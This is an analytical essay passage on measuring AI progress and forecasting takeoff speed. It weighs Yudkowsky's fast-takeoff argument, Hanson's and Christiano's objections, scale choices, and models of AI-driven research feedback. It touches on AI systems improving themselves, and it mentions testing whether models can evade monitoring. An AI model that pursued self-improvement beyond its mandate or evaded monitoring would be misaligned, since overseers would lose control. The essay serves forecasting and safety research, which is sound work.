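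Even a correct slope doesn't show that progress became seven times as fast in any other unit. Suppose the loss can never go below 0.5, and the part above that floor shrinks as C^(−0.1), where C is the amount of computation. Lowering the loss from 0.9 to 0.8 then takes about 18 times as much computation, and lowering it from 0.8 to 0.7 multiplies the computation by about 58 again. Equal reductions in loss therefore require very different increases in computation, and how much they differ depends on the floor, which nobody knows exactly.

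The relation between loss and ability is looser still. Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows. Faisal gives his figures for three OpenAI models with nearly the same loss, between 0.902 and 0.904. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score, GPT-4o scored 127, o1 scored 142.5 and o3 scored 149. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four, about 0.876, but scored only 137, below both o1 and o3.

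Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits for loss and other measurements, and cross each limit only when they can understand and monitor their models well enough. A limit on loss alone would have blocked GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that such a limit would give companies a reason to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

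Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a cap on perplexity. He fitted the capability scores of 19 open-weight reasoning models to their release dates and their base models' perplexity. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open-weight models overall. He doubts that the result can be assumed to hold for the leading closed models, but if it does, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

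Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, welcomes the record but lists two obvious problems. Perplexity measures only pretraining, which he considers no more than half of the picture, and scores depend on each model family's tokenizer and training data. By OpenAI's figures, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although GPT-5.2 was released almost three years later. Mowshowitz concludes that most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. He also quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

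Capability indexes don't show the break that appears in OpenAI's loss. Techkoll describes a possible explanation from METR researchers: models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens. A model could then get better at long problems even if it hardly improves at predicting the next token. So even within language models, a single unit measures one part of training and leaves out another that can matter as much.

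### The argument for a fast takeoff

Takeoff arguments ask more of a comparison than forecasts of a date do, because they use the history of one optimizer to predict how another will behave. Yudkowsky developed the best-known version in a debate with Hanson in 2008. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected the posts. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, then restated the question as one about returns on investment. The argument has four premises:

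1. Natural selection, brains and human culture are all optimizers, and each new one has produced results much faster than the one before.
2. As brains evolved in our ancestors, further optimization kept producing large gains in ability, with no sign of steeply rising costs.
3. People have never been able to use what they learned to redesign their own brains.
4. An AI could use its abilities to get more hardware and to improve its own algorithms.

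Yudkowsky concludes that an AI's growth would be much steeper than that of human civilization. The evidence for his first premise is that natural selection took more than three billion years to produce an animal that could farm, while farmers' descendants reached the Moon about 10,000 years later with nearly the same genes. This alone doesn't show that the next optimizer will be faster still, because three cases are too few to establish a trend.

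The second premise answers the worry that intelligence might be like many problems in computer science, where each equal step in performance takes several times as much computation as the last. If each step in intelligence took ten times as much computation as the one before, the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* should have taken ten times as long as the step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. But both took somewhere around two million years. Yudkowsky calls this version of the argument incredibly oversimplified but reaches roughly the same conclusion after a longer analysis.

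He illustrates the possible outcomes with k, a number from nuclear physics. In a pile of uranium, k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. For an AI, k would be the improvement that results from reinvesting one unit of improvement.

When k is below 1, self-improvement fizzles. For example, if a system gains only the natural logarithm of the work it invests, investing 1,000 units yields 6.908. Adding that gain to the investment raises the yield to just 6.915, and further rounds change almost nothing. When k is slightly above 1, growth resembles that of the world economy, a view Yudkowsky tentatively attributes to Hanson. When k is far above 1 and each round is short, growth is explosive.

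The first working pile, built in Chicago in 1942, also shows why k alone doesn't determine speed. Its k was 1.0006, and its output doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because it depended on the 0.6% of neutrons that appear after a delay, when the products of fission decay. If immediate neutrons had been enough to give the same k, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Similarly, two AIs could have the same k and very different takeoffs if one needs new chip factories for each round of improvement and the other only rewrites its software.

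Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) uses a ratio instead:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Bostrom uses "optimization power" to mean the amount of design effort that goes into a system, weighted by quality. It is an input, unlike tail bits, which measure a result. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. If effort is proportional to the system's intelligence I, then I grows exponentially when recalcitrance is constant and linearly when recalcitrance rises in proportion to I. If recalcitrance instead falls as 1/I, I grows at a rate proportional to I² and becomes infinite in a finite time.

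The ratio helps organise the disagreement, since people who expect a slow takeoff can say whether they expect less effort or more recalcitrance. But it doesn't predict anything until someone measures recalcitrance separately. If we calculate recalcitrance by dividing past effort by past improvement, the equation holds for any history. Effort and improvement also need units, and changing the unit of intelligence can turn constant recalcitrance into rising recalcitrance.

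### Hanson's objections

Hanson compared self-improving AI with an imaginary company, UberTool, that plans to use its tools to improve its tools until it can dominate most industries. He observed that tools have always helped to improve other tools, but that these bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. By his count, at most three in history had a large and lasting effect on the growth rate of the world economy.

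Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart led a skilled team for years, and in 1968 he showed a thousand professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. The tools did not make his team radically productive, even at improving tools. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team dispersed. Hanson doubts that a demonstration of modern software would have helped Engelbart much, because most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these insights usually come from a large community of builders and users.

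Yudkowsky replied that what matters is how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and how strongly it improves that work. For example, suppose a tool makes 10% of a team's work ten times as fast. The whole job then takes 91% of the original time, so the team is 1.10 times as fast. Further improvements to the tool can never make the team more than 1.11 times as fast as it was originally, because the tool doesn't help with the other 90% of the work. An AI that did all of the research would not have this limit.

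This is a good reply about Engelbart, but the same arithmetic applies to AI systems that do only most of the research. If AI made 95% of the work instantaneous and people had to do the rest at their old speed, research could go at most 20 times as fast. The strength of Hanson's objection therefore depends on which parts of research AI can do and how much any one system relies on improvements made elsewhere, both of which can be measured.

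Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the leader in a new technology pulls ahead. He thought leaks of information and shared standards had kept this lead smaller for farming and industry than for earlier innovations. The size of the lead is a separate question from the speed of world growth. Growth could accelerate sharply with dozens of companies at about the same level, or one company could pull far ahead while the world changed slowly.

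### What evolution was selecting for

In his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano objected to the second premise. A chimpanzee's brain is about a third the size of a human's, but chimpanzees are far less than a third as good at technology. If natural selection had favored engineering ability all along, this would be evidence that a modest increase in brainpower can bring a huge jump in ability. But chimpanzees' ancestors gained little from any talent for science, so selection had barely acted on it. Simple changes could then produce large gains once such talent became useful.

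He argued that AI developers try to make their systems useful at every stage. They should therefore find most of the easy improvements along the way, and progress should look more continuous than the jump from chimpanzee to human.

Christiano's objection also affects Yudkowsky's comparison of two equal stretches of evolution, which assumes that selection for cognition was about equally strong in both. If the later two million years included ten times as much selection for cognition, the comparison is no longer evidence against a steep rise in the selection needed for further gains. A reliable measure of bits of selection on brains would help settle this.

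The available measures are far too uncertain to use in forecasts or takeoff arguments. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated roughly six million years ago, or about 240,000 generations at 25 years each. Worden allows the brain a tenth of a bit per generation, which comes to 24,000 bits. Hledík and colleagues' limit of 600 bits per generation, which covers all traits, comes to 144 million bits. The totals differ by a factor of 6,000, and neither method can divide the bits between the two periods or show which ones improved cognition.

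One reply to Christiano is that culture could have caused a jump without any change in what selection favoured. Suppose our ancestors became steadily better at learning alone, but could not copy one another well enough for knowledge to accumulate. Once copying became reliable, each generation could add to what the last one knew, and abilities would rise quickly. AI systems might have a similar threshold, perhaps when they can use each other's research without human help. Developers who measured only how well a single system performs on its own would then get little warning.

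Another reply is that developers also train on substitutes for what they want. Pretraining, for example, doesn't directly select for scientific ability. When OpenAI added large-scale reinforcement learning, its models improved from 127 to 149 on the capability index at almost the same loss. In Christiano's terms, changing what the optimizer selected for released gains that were already within reach.

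In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that the capability trend for OpenAI's models became about twice as steep in 2024, around the arrival of reasoning models. Anthropic's trend did the same, but only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speed-up to AI agents that help with its research, but nostalgebraist suspects the cause was the same shift to reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made earlier. If so, a new training target gave each company one lasting increase in speed, and neither case yet shows AI improving itself at a growing rate.

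Christiano's objection removes much of the support that human evolution seemed to give to a sudden takeoff. But it doesn't show that takeoff would be slow, because his claim that developers find the easy gains early also needs evidence from AI.

### What survives a change of scale

Many claims about takeoff speed depend on how one measures intelligence. Suppose that intelligence improves according to

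dI/dt = I^a

where I starts at 1, t is time, and a describes how strongly present intelligence speeds up further improvement. If a = 1, I grows exponentially. But the logarithm of I has an equally good claim to be called intelligence, since it ranks every system in the same order, and it grows in a straight line. Someone who plots I reports an explosion, someone who plots its logarithm reports steady progress, and both are describing the same systems.

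If a is greater than 1, both I and its logarithm become infinite at time 1/(a − 1). This kind of growth is therefore still visible on a log scale, but not on some other scales, such as 1 − 1/I, which the table shows for a = 2.

| Time | I if a = 1 | Logarithm of I if a = 1 | I if a = 2 | Logarithm of I if a = 2 | 1 − 1/I if a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
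| 0.9 | 2.46 | 0.9 | 10 | 2.30 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 0.99 | 100 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

The last column also keeps every system in the same order, but it rises in a straight line and reaches 1 when I becomes infinite. We therefore can't tell from a ranking alone whether progress is exponential, whether returns are diminishing, or whether one year brought twice as much progress as another. These claims compare the sizes of improvements, so they need at least an interval scale.

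The date when AI reaches a given level doesn't depend on the scale used to score it. If AI matches an average programmer in March and the best programmer in June, the interval is three months however we number the levels in between. A claim that takeoff will last three months therefore needs only a ranking, dates, and two levels that people can recognise. Christiano proposed a similar test using world economic output, in which a takeoff counts as slow if output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within one year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, and doubling in one year means 100%.

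But to predict such an interval, we have to extend a trend, and a trend has a shape only on a particular scale. A ranking that placed gradient descent above natural selection would give us neither the trend nor the two levels.

Time horizons have this problem in practice. METR scores a model by how long people take to do the software tasks that the model completes half the time. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated these scores for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for the models. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Even if a model family improved steadily, its time horizon could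 have grown quickly through the first range and more slowly through the second.

To test whether AI capabilities have accelerated, Epoch AI fits several kinds of curve to its data, including straight lines with and without breaks, power laws and exponentials. These fits can show which shape best describes scores on a given index, but not whether the same shape would appear on another index that ranked the models identically.

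### What current takeoff models measure

Recent takeoff models focus on a feedback loop that developers can observe, in which AI does research that produces better AI. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examined this loop in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Their key quantity, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Doubling efficiency is equivalent to doubling compute, so the same chips can run about twice as many AI researchers.

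If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the value of r determines whether progress speeds up. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The table assumes the first doubling takes three months.

| r | Change in time from one doubling to the next | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 74 months |
| 1.0 | None | 30 months |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 19 months |

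Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, and a modest change in r cuts the time needed from six years to a year and a half. The total time is also proportional to the length of the first doubling. If research needs experiments that more researchers can't speed up, progress will be slower than the table shows. TasteVal tests one way around that limit by measuring how efficiently AI models use computation for experiments.

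This approach has a clear advantage over Bostrom's ratio because we can measure both quantities in r. Research effort can be counted in researcher-hours, and efficiency in the computation needed to reach a fixed result. But r describes the returns within one process, and it could change as researchers use up the easier ideas. A value that held for human researchers over the past decade might not hold for the next ten doublings.

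Other forecasters look for the level of ability at which the self-improvement loop would begin to matter. Alexander reports that the AI Futures team guessed that serious self-improvement would start when AI systems could handle projects that take people a few weeks to a few months. He adds that this threshold might correspond to a very different number on METR's graph.

Evaluators have also begun to measure how much AI already speeds up AI research, but the result depends heavily on what they count. Anthropic reported that its model Mythos Preview had led its staff to merge eight times as many lines of code, but it estimated that productivity had risen around fourfold and advised caution about that figure too. According to Faisal, Kaplan wants any agreement on the pace of AI development to include a measure of this acceleration, a capability score taken after all training, and tests of whether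 models can evade monitoring.

The closest outside look so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff saw internal evidence and could publish their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of this evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very unsure what it meant. Outsiders therefore can't yet use it to calculate r.
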